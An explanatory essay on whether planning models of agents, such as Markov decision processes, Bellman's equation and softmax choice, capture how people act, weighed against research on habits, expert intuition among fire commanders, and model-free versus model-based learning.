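# Do planning models of agents capture how people act?

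## What is a planning model of an agent, and what is the objection to it?

A planning model represents an agent (a person, a household, a firm, a character in a simulation) as choosing by looking ahead. The agent predicts where each course of action would lead, rates the possible outcomes with a number that economists call utility, and takes the course with the highest expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the idea its modern mathematical form in the 1940s, and researchers in economics, ecology, psychology and computer science now use versions of it to represent people. Critics object that people mostly act from habit, trained intuition or instinct, so a model in which they work out the consequences of every act misdescribes them.

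### How the model works

*Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, introduces the formal version with a simple example. An agent moves on a board four squares wide and three high. One exit is worth +1, another is worth −1, and each step is worth −0.04, so the agent has a reason to hurry. Each square is a *state*, and the *actions* are Up, Down, Left and Right. An action moves the agent in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and sideways with probability 0.2, and an agent that hits a wall stays put. These probabilities form the *transition model*, which gives the chance of each possible next state for every state and action. The values of the exits and steps determine the *utility*, though writers on machine learning usually call the value of a single step a reward. The model is a Markov decision process if the next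 state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

To solve this problem, the agent needs a *policy*, a mapping from each state to an action or to a probability for each action. No fixed list of moves is enough. The obvious list (Up, Up, Right, Right, Right) brings the agent to the good exit only about a third of the time, because one slip puts it on a square where the next move on the list makes no sense.

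To find the best policy, the agent has to count later steps as well as the present one. It adds up their utilities, usually shrinking each further step by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a benefit ten steps away counts for about a third of the same benefit now. Adding up every possible future directly would take forever, and the mathematician Richard Bellman supplied the way round this in the 1950s. The value of a state equals the utility of the next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads, averaged over the possible landing places, on the assumption that the agent picks the best action. In symbols:

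$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[u(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

Here V(s) is the value of state s, u(s,a) is the utility of taking action a there, and P(s′|s,a) is the probability of landing in s′. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the equation turns a sum of infinitely many terms into a relation between one state and the next. A computer can start with arbitrary guesses for V, compute the right-hand side for every state, use the results as new guesses, and repeat until the values settle.

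We can apply the equation, with no discounting, to the bottom-left corner of the board. The corner has a value of 0.705, the square above it 0.762 and the square to its right 0.655. Going Up therefore has an expected value of 0.8 × 0.762 + 0.1 × 0.655 + 0.1 × 0.705, or about 0.746. The same calculation gives 0.711 for Left, 0.700 for Down and 0.671 for Right. Up has the highest value, and subtracting 0.04 for the step gives the corner's own value, apart from rounding.

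The same planning model produces quite different behavior when the utilities change. With a penalty of 0.04 per step, the agent takes the long way round to avoid slipping into the bad exit. With a penalty of 0.2, it risks the shortcut. Above about 1.63, it heads for the nearest exit, even the bad one. The agent's behavior also depends on how many moves it has left to plan for. From the third square of the bottom row, an agent with three moves left must go straight up past the bad exit, while one with a hundred has time for the detour.

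People do not reliably take the best option even by their own lights, so most models of human behaviour soften the "max". Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, use the common choice rule, *softmax*, in which the probability of an action grows exponentially with its expected utility (EU):

$$P(a\mid s)\propto e^{\alpha\,EU(s,a)}$$

The parameter α sets how strongly the agent favors better options. When α is zero, the agent chooses at random, and as α grows, the probability that it takes the best option approaches 1. With two options, it chooses the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−α × gap)), where the gap is the difference in value between them. Evans and colleagues' agent also expects the same noise in its own future choices, whereas the agent in Bellman's equation expects to choose perfectly from the next step on.

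Once an agent has computed its policy, it has done all its planning and need not deliberate again. Russell and Norvig remark that a finished policy describes a simple reflex agent, which registers the state, looks up the action in a table and performs it. This complicates the dispute, because a person following a well-made routine and a planner consulting a stored policy may look identical until the world changes and the table goes out of date.

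### A commuter and a new bridge

In this invented example, a commuter drives to work every weekday. The usual road takes 30 minutes and the alternative takes 45. Then a bridge opens, the news reports it, and the alternative drops to 24 minutes. Utility is minus the number of minutes on the road, and α is 0.5 per minute. If the alternative now takes 10 minutes to the river and 14 beyond it, the planner adds −10 and −14, without discounting, to get −24.

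Before the bridge opens, the usual road is 15 minutes better. Multiplying by 0.5 gives 7.5, and 1/(1 + e^(−7.5)) is 99.9%, so the planner takes the usual road on all but about one morning in 1,800. After the bridge opens, the alternative is 6 minutes better. Multiplying by 0.5 gives 3, and the planner takes the new route on 95% of mornings. The remaining 5% is about one working day a month on the old road, scattered at random. These trips don't represent attachment to the old road, because the model doesn't include attachment.

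The model also predicts when the switch will happen. The planner changes road on the first morning after the news, without ever having driven across the bridge. It stores its beliefs about travel times separately from what it wants, so a report about travel times is enough to change its choice.

### Where planners stand in for people

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the approach but calls its central assumption "wildly successful" and the foundation of modern economics. *Fundamental and Real-World Challenges in Economics* (Helbing and Balietti, 2010), written after the financial crisis, says the dominant approach in the discipline was still *homo economicus*, an agent with nearly unlimited memory and processing power who finds the best possible course of action and carries it out without mistakes. This is the most extreme form of the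 planning model, of which the softmax commuter is a milder version.

Social scientists also put planners into agent-based models, simulations in which many individuals interact and the researcher observes the overall pattern. Srinivasa and Deshmukh (2021), in *Paradigms of Computational Agency*, note that utility-maximising agents have been especially attractive for simulating policies, with each agent representing a human stakeholder. The agents in *PsychSim* (Pynadath and Marsella, 2005) also have beliefs about one another, so an agent considers who sent a message when deciding whether to believe it. Designers of game-playing agents use the same formalism. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the value functions of agents in video games as utility functions over states and actions.

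Cognitive scientists use the planner slightly differently. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed that people understand one another by inverse planning. An observer assumes that others plan more or less rationally, and works out which goals and beliefs would make a planner act as they did. Because this is a theory about observers, it could be right even if the people they observe hardly plan at all.

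*A framework for mapping and comparing behavioural theories* (Schlüter, Baeza and colleagues, 2017) reports that most applications of formal models in natural resource management represent human behaviour with the rational actor model, despite growing evidence of its shortcomings there. *Cognition and behavior in context* (Constantino, Schlüter and colleagues, 2021) found that decision support tools such as cost–benefit analysis still rested largely on rational choice assumptions. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Putting humans into the equations* (2016) describes six simulated fishers from the 2017 paper, one rational and five alternatives. The rational one works out the net benefit of fishing from perfect knowledge of fish, costs, prices and everyone else's behaviour. Another maximises utility using only the knowledge it has, a habitual one keeps fishing the same way as long as the returns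 meet its needs, and a fourth copies what most others do. The remaining two follow psychological theories of attitudes and of risk.

"Rational actor" is a looser term than "planning model", since it also covers a fisher who maximises this season's profit and ignores next year's stock. The same caution applies to a more recent figure. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI systems with human values and judged that 87% used utility maximisation, openly or implicitly. Much of this use follows from the standard training methods, which fit a reward function to people's judgements and then optimise it. Researchers can use these methods without taking any view on how people motivate themselves to work.

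### Habit, routine, intuition and instinct

Critics tend to treat several kinds of unplanned action as one. A *habit* is an action triggered by a familiar cue because the person has repeated it there before, regardless of what its outcome is now worth. For example, a commuter may turn the wheel out of habit on reaching a familiar junction. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) gives a compact model of habit for simulated people, in which each agent has a memory of cue–action pairs, each with a strength. A habit's score depends on how well its cue matches the situation and how strong the habit is, so the commuter's travel time would not affect it.

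A *routine* is a regular sequence of actions, but it isn't necessarily a habit. Somebody may leave at 7:40 and take the same road every day because they worked out on Sunday that this gets them past the school before the traffic builds up. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) separates explicit routines, which a person can recite or write down, from implicit ones, which guide conduct although nobody could spell them out. Its example of an implicit routine is avoiding obscenity without being able to define it.

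*Intuition* is a fast judgement made by recognition, without consciously comparing options. An experienced driver glances at the brake lights ahead and knows that the road is blocked. Such a judgement, unlike a habit, can serve a plan. The driver may then think hard about which exit to take. An *instinctive response* is an unlearned reaction, such as freezing at a threat, though new cues can come to trigger it. After a bad crash, a driver may tense at the sight of the junction where it happened.

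The distinctions matter because these kinds of action differ from planning in different ways. A habit does not depend on what the outcome is currently worth. Intuition may take the outcome into account and leave out only the comparison of options, and a routine may be a stored plan.

### Three different complaints

One objection is that people do not go through the planner's steps. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) list those steps as identifying options, evaluating their consequences and selecting the one with the highest expected value. They propose that a person instead completes a pattern, in effect answering the question of what someone like them does in a situation like this. On this view, the commuter takes the usual road because that is how a person like them gets to work. *A theory of appropriateness with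 applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) presents an earlier form of the idea and assumes, rather than shows, that appropriateness guides people more often than practical goals do.

The objection is about how people choose, and it implies little about which road the commuter will take. Leibo and colleagues grant that rational-choice theories can explain many of the same phenomena, but argue that their own theory is simpler because it doesn't need a modeller to supply utilities from outside. That is debatable, since they drop the utility function but assume that everybody's brain contains something that works like a trained language model. A model can match people's choices and still be wrong about how they make them, so the relevant evidence is how long a choice takes, whether a distracting task disrupts it, what people report having considered, and whether they keep acting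 the same way once the outcome has lost its worth.

A second complaint is that the planner predicts the wrong behaviour. Choices are the right evidence for testing this, especially choices made after circumstances change, as when the bridge opened. Softmax noise can explain fewer wrong predictions than one might expect. Suppose that nearly all commuters used the old road before the bridge opened, then split evenly between the old road and the bridge. The model predicts an even split only if α is zero, but then it also predicts an even split before the bridge opened, which is false. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that people depart from the optimum in systematic ways, for example through framing effects and loss aversion, and that random error does not reproduce a systematic departure. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit.

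A failed prediction does not always count against planning, however, because the modeller may have got the agent's constraints, beliefs or utilities wrong. A critic has to rule this out before blaming the decision rule. Constantino and colleagues describe families who buy firewood daily although they own a gas cooker and gas is cheaper. Refilling the bottle means paying for a month's gas at once, and a planner without enough cash would also buy firewood. The modeller may also be wrong about beliefs, since the commuter who stays on the old road may never have seen the news.

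Critics who make the last complaint concede the most, since they say only that planning models fit some of what people do and not the rest. Helbing and Balietti hold that people think strategically mainly in important new situations. In everyday ones, people seem to settle for what is good enough, and they often follow routine, as when they step around other pedestrians in a crowd. Constantino and colleagues similarly report that people tend to weigh costs and benefits in decisions about money, but to follow roles or rules when their identity is at stake. If that is right, a planning model might describe how a commuter chooses a house but not how they drive home to it. A single experiment on one choice cannot test this claim. Testing it takes observations across many ordinary situations and an independent way to tell which ones people treat as new or important. Otherwise, researchers may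 end up calling situations important just because the planning model fit them.

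## How often do people act without weighing options?

An observer can rarely see whether someone compared options before acting, so researchers rely on indirect measures that may indicate it. Some count how often people repeat an action in the same place, some ask whether an action felt automatic, and some ask experts what alternatives they considered. The resulting figures range from about a third of everyday behaviour to nearly nine-tenths, and much of the variation comes from differences in what each team counted.

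### Habits counted by repetition

The best-known figure is that 43% of everyday behaviour is habitual. It comes from a study of 209 undergraduates in Texas by Wood, Quinn and Kashy (2002), in *Habits in Everyday Life*. For two days, the students wore watches that chimed every hour, and at each chime they wrote down everything they were doing and thinking. They also rated how often they had done each thing in the past month and whether they usually did it in the same place. An action counted as a habit if they did it "just about every day" and usually in the same location. In the team's first study, 70 students recorded a single action each hour for one day, and 35% of the actions were habits. Wood, Tam and Guerrero Witt (2005), in *Changing circumstances disrupting habits*, cite a diary study of a community sample that found 47% using a similar measure, so the result is not limited to students.

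This count doesn't measure how the person chose. The commuter in the earlier example, who plans, would be counted as acting out of habit as long as the roads stayed the same.

Wood and colleagues measured thought separately, by having two raters compare what each student was thinking with what the student was doing. In the larger study, students were thinking about what they were doing during 44% of habits and 60% of other actions. They were thinking about something else during 51% of habits and 36% of other actions, and the raters could not classify the rest. The ease of habitual activities does not fully explain the difference, because it also appeared within the same activities. When students watched television or drove as a habit, they were thinking about it 28% of the time, compared with 49% when they did these things less regularly.

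If 43% of actions were habits and students were thinking about something else during 51% of those, then about 22% of all actions were both habitual and unattended. This rough estimate from averages is about half the 43% usually quoted.

Even the 22% doesn't isolate actions done without weighing options. A student who thought about how good the bread was while eating it counted as thinking about eating, though no choice was involved. A student who compared two routes before leaving, then worried about an exam on the way, counted as thinking about something else. The students' later ratings of how much they had thought about each action beforehand are a better clue. These averaged 2.19 on a scale from 1 to 5, which suggests that most everyday actions follow little prior thought. Habits scored about 0.6 lower than other actions.

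Some psychologists prefer to keep defining habit by repetition. Dutriaux, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *The Situated Assessment Method (SAM2)*, define a habit by how regularly someone does a thing when the chance arises. By this definition, going to mass every Christmas Eve is as habitual as turning off the light on leaving a room, and whether either act is automatic remains a question for research. This definition is consistent, but it means a modeller cannot take 43% as the share of behaviour that happens without planning.

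### Starting an action and carrying it out

More recently, *How habitual is everyday life?* (Rebar, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) asked 105 adults in Britain and Australia directly about automaticity, prompting them six times a day for a week. Each prompt asked what the person was doing, how far they had started it without conscious thought, how automatically they were doing it, and how much they had wanted to do it (Rebar, 2025, *Most of your actions are driven by habit, not thought*). Habit started 65% of the actions and helped to carry out 88%, and 76% matched the person's intentions.

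People start an action by habit when a familiar cue selects it, and they carry it out by habit when they go through the steps with little attention. Questionnaires separate the two by their wording. *A Systematic Review Examining the Relationship Between Habit and Physical Activity Behavior* (Feil, Allion and colleagues, 2021) gives examples in which one item asks whether "deciding to exercise" is something the person does automatically, and another asks the same about what happens "once I am exercising".

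A commuter who gets into the car each morning without considering the train has started the drive by habit. Someone driving to an unfamiliar hospital has chosen the trip deliberately, but still brakes and changes gear without thinking. Rebar and colleagues count an action as carried out by habit if its steps run at least partly on autopilot, and nearly all adult activities would meet that test. A model of whether people drive or take the train represents the choice of an action, so the relevant figure is the 65% started by habit, and the 88% carried out by habit has little bearing on it. The two rates don't always rise together. The study found that people started exercise by habit more often than other kinds of action, but carried it out by habit less often.

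The overlap between habit and intention matters more for the dispute about planning. The University of Surrey's *Our actions are dictated by “autopilot”, not choice, finds new study* (2025) reports that 46% of behaviours were both triggered by habit and in line with conscious intentions, which fits poorly with the release's title. By subtraction, about 30% were intended but not triggered by habit, a little under 20% were triggered by habit but not intended, and around 5% were neither.

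People intended about seven in ten of the actions that habit started and about six in seven of the others. That difference is far smaller than the word "autopilot" suggests. Rebar's explanation is that people seldom bother to repeat something that serves no purpose. A passenger may stand at the same spot on the platform every morning without thinking about it, but if that spot is good for finding a seat, a planner who wanted a seat would stand there too.

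However, the 46% does not confirm planning models, because a person can want to do something without having compared it with an alternative. Acting in line with an intention is a weaker standard than choosing the best option. We also can't infer from the figure what the passenger would do if the train began stopping further along the platform. Laboratory tests of habit address this problem by changing the value of an outcome to see whether behavior changes too.

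The same action can also involve both habit and deliberate effort. Saunders and More (2024), in *Some habits are more work than others*, asked 238 people in Britain about health-related behaviours ranging from flossing to vigorous exercise. Participants rated how automatically they decided to do each one and how complex it was, then ticked which of 19 self-regulation strategies they had used in the past week. They most often reported reminding themselves why they did the activity and thinking of its good consequences (34% of occasions).

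People used about 0.5 strategies for the simplest behaviours when they had a strong habit, and 1.3 when they had no habit. With a strong habit, they used 1.3 strategies for behaviours at the midpoint of the complexity scale and 2.5 for those near the top, where habit no longer made a clear difference. That last result is shaky because few of the most complex behaviours were strong habits. Thinking about the benefits of a run is also different from weighing it against a swim, but it does involve the consequences of the action, which a pure cue-and-response account leaves out.

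Rebar writes that people automate about two-thirds of their daily decisions, but the prompts sampled moments rather than decisions. A prompt is far more likely to fall within a three-hour stretch of work than within the two seconds it takes to lock a door, and two hourly chimes may fall within the same lecture. Both surveys therefore measure something closer to a share of waking time than a share of decisions. They also give an evening of television as much weight as an evening spent deciding whether to move house, though the second may matter far more to a simulation of the housing market.

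### Can people report what they do automatically?

Asking people is an odd way to study actions that happen without awareness. *Dynamic representations of theory testing in physical activity using ecological momentary assessment* raises two difficulties with asking at the time of the action. The question may interrupt the automatic process it is meant to record, and answering it requires the self-awareness that automatic actions are supposed to lack. Asking later avoids the interruption but relies on memory.

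McLaurin, Gardner and colleagues (2024), in *Do people rely more on habits when sleepy?*, detail what is evidently the same survey as Rebar's. Participants rated two statements about their decision to act, "I did automatically" and "I did without thinking", from 1 to 7. McLaurin and colleagues acknowledge the doubts about self-reported habit, but argue that people only need to notice a habit's symptoms, such as already holding the phone, and don't have to observe the habit at work. They add that people generally understand the questions and that the answers predict behaviour in a way consistent with habit theory.

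That is a reasonable defence of using the scale to compare one action with another, but it gives less support to a headline percentage. Any count of "habitual" actions requires a cutoff on the scale. The average score was 4.34, close to the midpoint of 4, and many answers are likely to lie near the middle, so a stricter cutoff could lower the 65% considerably.

The sample is also skewed. The researchers recruited through social media, 71% of participants were women, and participants chose the two-hour windows in which they would be free to answer. They probably avoided times when they would be driving or in a difficult meeting. But they answered an average of 36 of the 42 prompts, so the results don't rest on a few convenient moments.

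Most of the doubts about the exact percentage shouldn't affect what these data show about how habit scores vary. More than two-thirds of the variation was between different moments in the same person's week, and less than a third was between people. A modeller who divides a simulated population into habitual agents and planning agents would miss most of that variation.

### Fire commanders and the missing alternatives

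People can act without weighing options even when they aren't acting out of habit. An expert may pay close attention to a situation that has never occurred in quite the same form and still consider only one course of action. The classic evidence comes from *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1988), a study for the US Army. Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed 26 fire officers, who had an average of 23 years' experience, about 32 difficult incidents, mostly from the previous year. They identified 156 decision points in these accounts and classified how the officer had settled on an action at each one.

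| How the officer settled on an action | Pumping station fire | All other incidents | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Recognised a typical situation | 10 | 114 | 124 |
| Recalled a particular earlier case | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Compared options | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Devised a new option | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Total | 22 | 134 | 156 |

Officers relied on recognition at 127 of the 156 decision points, or 81%, counting the three recalled cases. They compared options at 18, just under 12%. When they did, they usually based their choice on one consideration, such as safety or speed. One officer had to get a firefighter into an attic after the stairs had burned, and chose a hand ladder instead of the remains of the staircase because it was safer.

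Officers compared options more often at the pumping station fire, at 8 of 22 decision points (36%), against 7% elsewhere. (In their text, Klein and colleagues give a higher figure for the pumping station, about 59%.) An oil tank had ruptured in midwinter, and companies from six small towns fought the blaze for a week without having seen anything like it. Inexperience may have led the officers to deliberate more, but they also had hours or days to think and made many of the decisions in groups, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the difference came from inexperience.

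The reliability of the 12% figure depends on how the researchers identified decision points. Klein and colleagues defined a decision point as a moment when the officer could have taken a different course, and they say that this part of the analysis was largely inferential. Officers rarely saw themselves as choosing. When an officer could name no alternative, the interviewers asked what a foolish novice might have done, and sometimes they suggested an option themselves. Every point added in this way lowers the share of decisions that involved comparison. By the researchers' count, officers had more than one option in mind at only 28 points, and they compared options at 16 of those. Comparison was therefore rare mainly because officers seldom had a second option in mind.

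The interviews were also retrospective, and four of the incidents were more than five years old. An officer who discarded an alternative in half a second might well have forgotten it, and psychologists had already shown that people can be wrong about what influenced them. No one formally checked whether different coders would classify the same account the same way.

The researchers are also unlikely to have simply heard what they hoped to hear. They had expected officers to compare two options at a time, and their questions looked for deliberation first. They also picked hard incidents, where hesitation should have been most common. Still, they describe the interviews as a source of hypotheses and do not call them firm evidence for their model.

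### The recognition-primed decision model

Klein and colleagues built their *recognition-primed decision model* from these accounts. In the model, the officer first matches the scene to a familiar type, such as a fire climbing through a vertical shaft. From this match, the officer recognizes which goals are realistic, which cues to watch, what should happen next, and what one normally does. In the simplest case, the officer then takes that usual action. Klein (1995), in *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, recalls a firefighter who insisted that he never made decisions. Asked why he had taken his hoses into a burning house, he answered that attacking from outside would have driven the fire deeper into the building.

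The firefighter's answer refers to consequences, although he was not aware of weighing any. His report alone is not enough to tell whether he was applying a policy that he or his teachers had worked out long before, or came up with the reason afterwards.

The match also creates expectations, and a second stage begins when they fail. One officer led his crew into a house and sprayed the apparent source of the fire. The water had little effect, and the room grew very hot and strangely quiet. Without knowing why, he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed because the real fire was in the basement. He credited a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues infer that he had noticed a pattern of heat, sound and water that didn't fit an ordinary house fire. An officer in this position has to work out what kind of situation it is before a suitable action can come to mind.

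At the third stage, the officer tests an action by imagining it. The officer carries it out if it seems to work, and otherwise alters it or drops it and turns to the next one. In one rescue, a semi-conscious woman was hanging face down from the metal supports of a motorway sign while two firefighters held on to her. The commander first thought of the standard harness, which fastens from the front, but when he imagined turning her over to fit it, he saw that this would endanger everyone. He rejected a rescue strap for the same reason, then tried to think of another way to use it and found nothing simple enough. Then he thought of a ladder belt, which fastens from behind, and called for one. This took less than a minute, and he never compared one option with another.

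This is a short piece of planning, because the commander predicted where an action would lead and judged the result, as a planning model requires. In terms of Bellman's equation, he estimated the value of one action without searching for the action with the highest value. He was *satisficing*, the economist Herbert Simon's word for taking the first option that is good enough. De Groot found something similar in chess grandmasters, who explored a favoured move in depth. Klein and colleagues did not code imagined trials separately, so the 81% of decisions made without comparing options includes an unknown number in which the officer looked ahead before acting. Critics of planning models overreach if they cite the 81% as the share of decisions made without foresight.

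The study also counts against replacing the planner with a list of simple rules. Klein and colleagues looked for fixed procedures that a complete novice could safely follow and found none. "If the roof is about to collapse, get out" is sound advice, but useless to somebody who can't tell when a roof is about to collapse. One officer could tell from how spongy the roof felt underfoot. Much of the skill lay in recognising the state, which planning models and rule-based models both usually assume the agent already knows.

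### When expert intuition deserves trust

Klein and colleagues studied how officers decided and did not grade the decisions, some of which were poor. The woman on the motorway sign slipped through the ladder belt, which was made for a firefighter in a thick coat, and fell into the arms of a crew on a ladder below. The commander realised afterwards that a rope around her wrists would have been better. He had never considered it, because rescuers no longer thought of rope as a main tool. People who take the first acceptable option will sometimes miss a better one, and experts can misjudge what is acceptable.

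Klein later examined when to trust such judgements with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on the errors of intuition. Their paper *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) sets two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for its cues to help predict what will happen, and the person must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice and good feedback. Burning buildings meet the first condition fairly well, and a commander who directs water at the wrong spot usually finds out within a minute. Cues predict much less in stock picking and long-range political forecasting, and decades of experience do not make up for that. Some stock pickers and forecasters will still be right by luck and mistake it for skill. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise against relying on how confident an expert feels, since people can be just as sure of an unfounded intuition.

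## How do habits and instinctive responses produce action?

To find out what drives a repeated action, experimenters remove the reason for it and watch whether the action continues. Counting how often a passenger stands at the same spot on the platform cannot show whether the passenger still stands there to get a seat.

### Spoiling the outcome

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed the standard method, the *outcome devaluation test*, with rats in the early 1980s. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the pellets unattractive by letting the rat eat as many as it likes or by pairing them with a drug that makes it sick. The rat then returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything. If it presses less than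 it would for food it still wants, it must know that pressing brings pellets and combine that knowledge with how little it now wants them. Psychologists call such an action *goal-directed*. If the rat presses just as much, they call the action a *habit*.

To test whether a rat presses a lever out of habit, experimenters make the food it has been working for unpleasant, then let it press the lever without delivering any food. If pellets still arrived, even a rat without foresight could learn from each unpleasant mouthful to stop pressing. Rats with moderate training press less once the food has been spoiled, but rats with extensive training keep pressing, which suggests that repetition alone can make an action continue when it no longer serves its purpose.

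### Stored values and the commuter

Computer scientists have two kinds of learner that behave roughly like these two groups of rats. A *model-based* learner has a model of where its actions lead, and uses it to compute their values when it has to choose, as the planner in Bellman's equation does. A *model-free* learner has no such model. It keeps a stored value for each action and adjusts it by trial and error:

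$$Q\leftarrow Q+\alpha\,(r-Q)$$

Q is the stored value of an action, r is the reward the action has just brought, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1 (not the α in the softmax rule). The difference r − Q, the *reward prediction error*, is how much better or worse the reward was than the learner expected. With a learning rate of 0.2, the stored value moves a fifth of the way towards each new reward. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) gives a longer form of the rule for chains of actions, in which an action also gets credit for leading to a promising state.

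Suppose the commuter is a model-free learner. Past drives have left stored values of −30 for the usual road and −45 for the alternative, and the commuter chooses between them by the same softmax rule as before. Until the bridge opens, this commuter's choices are indistinguishable from the planner's. When the bridge cuts the alternative to 24 minutes, the planner switches straight away, but the habit learner cannot use the news. Its only record of the alternative is the stored −45, which changes only when the commuter drives that way, about once in 1,800 mornings.

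Each try makes the next one more likely:

| Tries of the new route so far | Its stored value | Chance of taking it on a given morning |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | −45.0 | 0.06% |
| 1 | −40.8 | 0.45% |
| 2 | −37.4 | 2.4% |
| 3 | −34.8 | 8.5% |
| 4 | −32.6 | 21% |
| 5 | −30.9 | 39% |
| 6 | −29.5 | 56% |

The new route overtakes the old one on the sixth try. At 250 working days a year, the first try comes after about seven years on average, and the sixth comes a little over a year after the first.

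The seven years is not a forecast for real commuters, who have other reasons to try a new road, such as curiosity or a passenger who insists on it. If the usual road closed for six mornings, the learner would make all six trips on the new road within a fortnight. A model-free learner may also go for years without noticing that another road has got better, but it notices within a week when its usual road gets worse. Suppose that, before the bridge, roadworks had lengthened the usual drive to 60 minutes. The learner drives that road every day, so four mornings would be enough to push its stored value below −45.

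### Which system takes control?

People both plan and act from habit, so a theory of action needs to explain when they do each. Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that the brain runs a planning system and a habit system at once. In their model, each system estimates how uncertain its own values are, and the more certain one controls the action. Planning has the advantage early on because it makes better use of limited experience. A single report about a bridge changes the value of every route that crosses it, whereas the habit system's stored values need many repetitions to become accurate. But planning through a long chain of consequences takes so much computation that it requires shortcuts, which introduce errors that practice does not remove. After enough repetition in a stable environment, the stored values become more accurate than the planned ones.

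This would explain why heavily trained rats keep pressing. It also fits de Wit and colleagues' remark that rats trained with a choice of two responses stay goal-directed even after long training, since each response gets less practice. The two systems may cooperate as well as compete. Kool (2018) gives the example of someone who habitually checks the traffic reports before leaving work, and then uses them to plan a route. A commuter with that habit would find out about the bridge.

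Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed the *two-step task* to see both systems in the same choices, and reported it in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*. Seventeen people each played about 200 rounds for money. Each round began with a choice between two Tibetan characters. Each character led to its own coloured screen 70% of the time and to the other screen 30% of the time. The screen offered a second pair of options, each with its own chance of paying out. These chances drifted slowly so that the players always had something to learn.

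Suppose the left character usually leads to a green screen. A participant picks it, lands on the pink screen instead, and wins. A model-free learner is more likely to pick the left character again, because picking it ended in a win. A model-based learner is more likely to pick the right character, because it usually leads to the pink screen.

Participants showed signs of both strategies. A win made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but the effect was smaller when they had reached the winning screen by the unusual route. Daw and colleagues fitted a formula that blends the two sets of values, and the median participant gave 61% of the weight to stored values and 39% to planned ones. These weights apply within each choice, so they don't mean that people chose by habit 61% of the time. In brain scans, a signal in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain, reflected both kinds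 of value, although many researchers had expected it to track only model-free prediction errors.

Much of the apparent model-free learning in the two-stage task may come from participants misunderstanding the task, as Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) argue in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*. *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* recounts how they reached this view by accident, when participants in their own version of the task behaved in a way that neither model-free learning nor planning could explain. Suspecting a misunderstanding, they replaced the abstract instructions with a story in which events had physical causes, and almost all sign of model-free learning vanished. They also simulated agents that only planned, but with a mistaken idea of the task, and the usual analysis classified these agents as mixing planning with model-free learning.

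That result has not settled the question. When other researchers gave the same story to 59 students, they found a mixture again, and excluding students who had misunderstood it made little difference. Castro Rodrigues (2022) first had people play a more complex version of the task without explaining how it worked. They began as model-free learners, and only a minority became planners with experience. Planning increased strongly once they were given the explanation.

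The studies differ on how much model-free learning remains after good instructions, but they all find that people plan more after an explanation. The better model for simulating commuters therefore depends on how they hear about the bridge. The planner is a fair guess if the news explains the new route and the time it saves. If the bridge opens without notice, commuters have to discover its value by driving over it, and the habit learner may come closer.

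### Habits without values

The habit learner depends on rewards, which is odd for a model of habit. Its stored values are out of date, but they still record how well things went. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* (2025) contrasts two laws that the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed over a century ago. Under the *law of effect*, people repeat what has brought them rewards, while under the less famous *law of exercise*, they repeat what they have done before, whether or not it brought a reward.

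Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig built a theory of habit on the second idea in 2019. They tested it in a computer simulation and not on animals or people, as The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019) explains. A simple rule for such a habit looks like the earlier one with the reward taken out:

$$H\leftarrow H+\alpha\,(c-H)$$

H is the strength of the habit, and c is 1 if the agent has just taken the action and 0 if it has just done something else.

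The two rules make different predictions about the commuter. Suppose that, before there is a bridge, the usual road closes for a working week and the commuter takes the 45-minute alternative five times. The value learner returns to the usual road as soon as it reopens, since it has learned nothing new. A learner that only repeats itself, with a learning rate of 0.2, ends the week with a strength of 0.67 for the slow road and 0.33 for the usual one, so it favours the slow road. Few people would behave like that for long. In the full theory, a goal-directed system works alongside the habits and can override them.

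Some of the evidence favours habits without values. If habits were stored values, people who rely heavily on stored values in the two-step task (model-free learning) should also keep working for outcomes that have lost their value. De Wit and colleagues cite three studies that found no such connection. People who planned more in the task adjusted better when outcomes lost their value, but model-free learning made no difference. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024) tested the repetition theory more directly in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* by varying how often people made a response separately from how much it earned. The more often participants had made a choice in training, the stronger the habit was afterwards, and its strength had little to do with value-based measures of habit.

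Habits may form through a dopamine signal that reinforces repeated actions whatever their outcome. Technology Networks' *Why do we keep doing things that don't feel rewarding?* reports that researchers found this signal in mice, in addition to the familiar dopamine signal for reward prediction errors.

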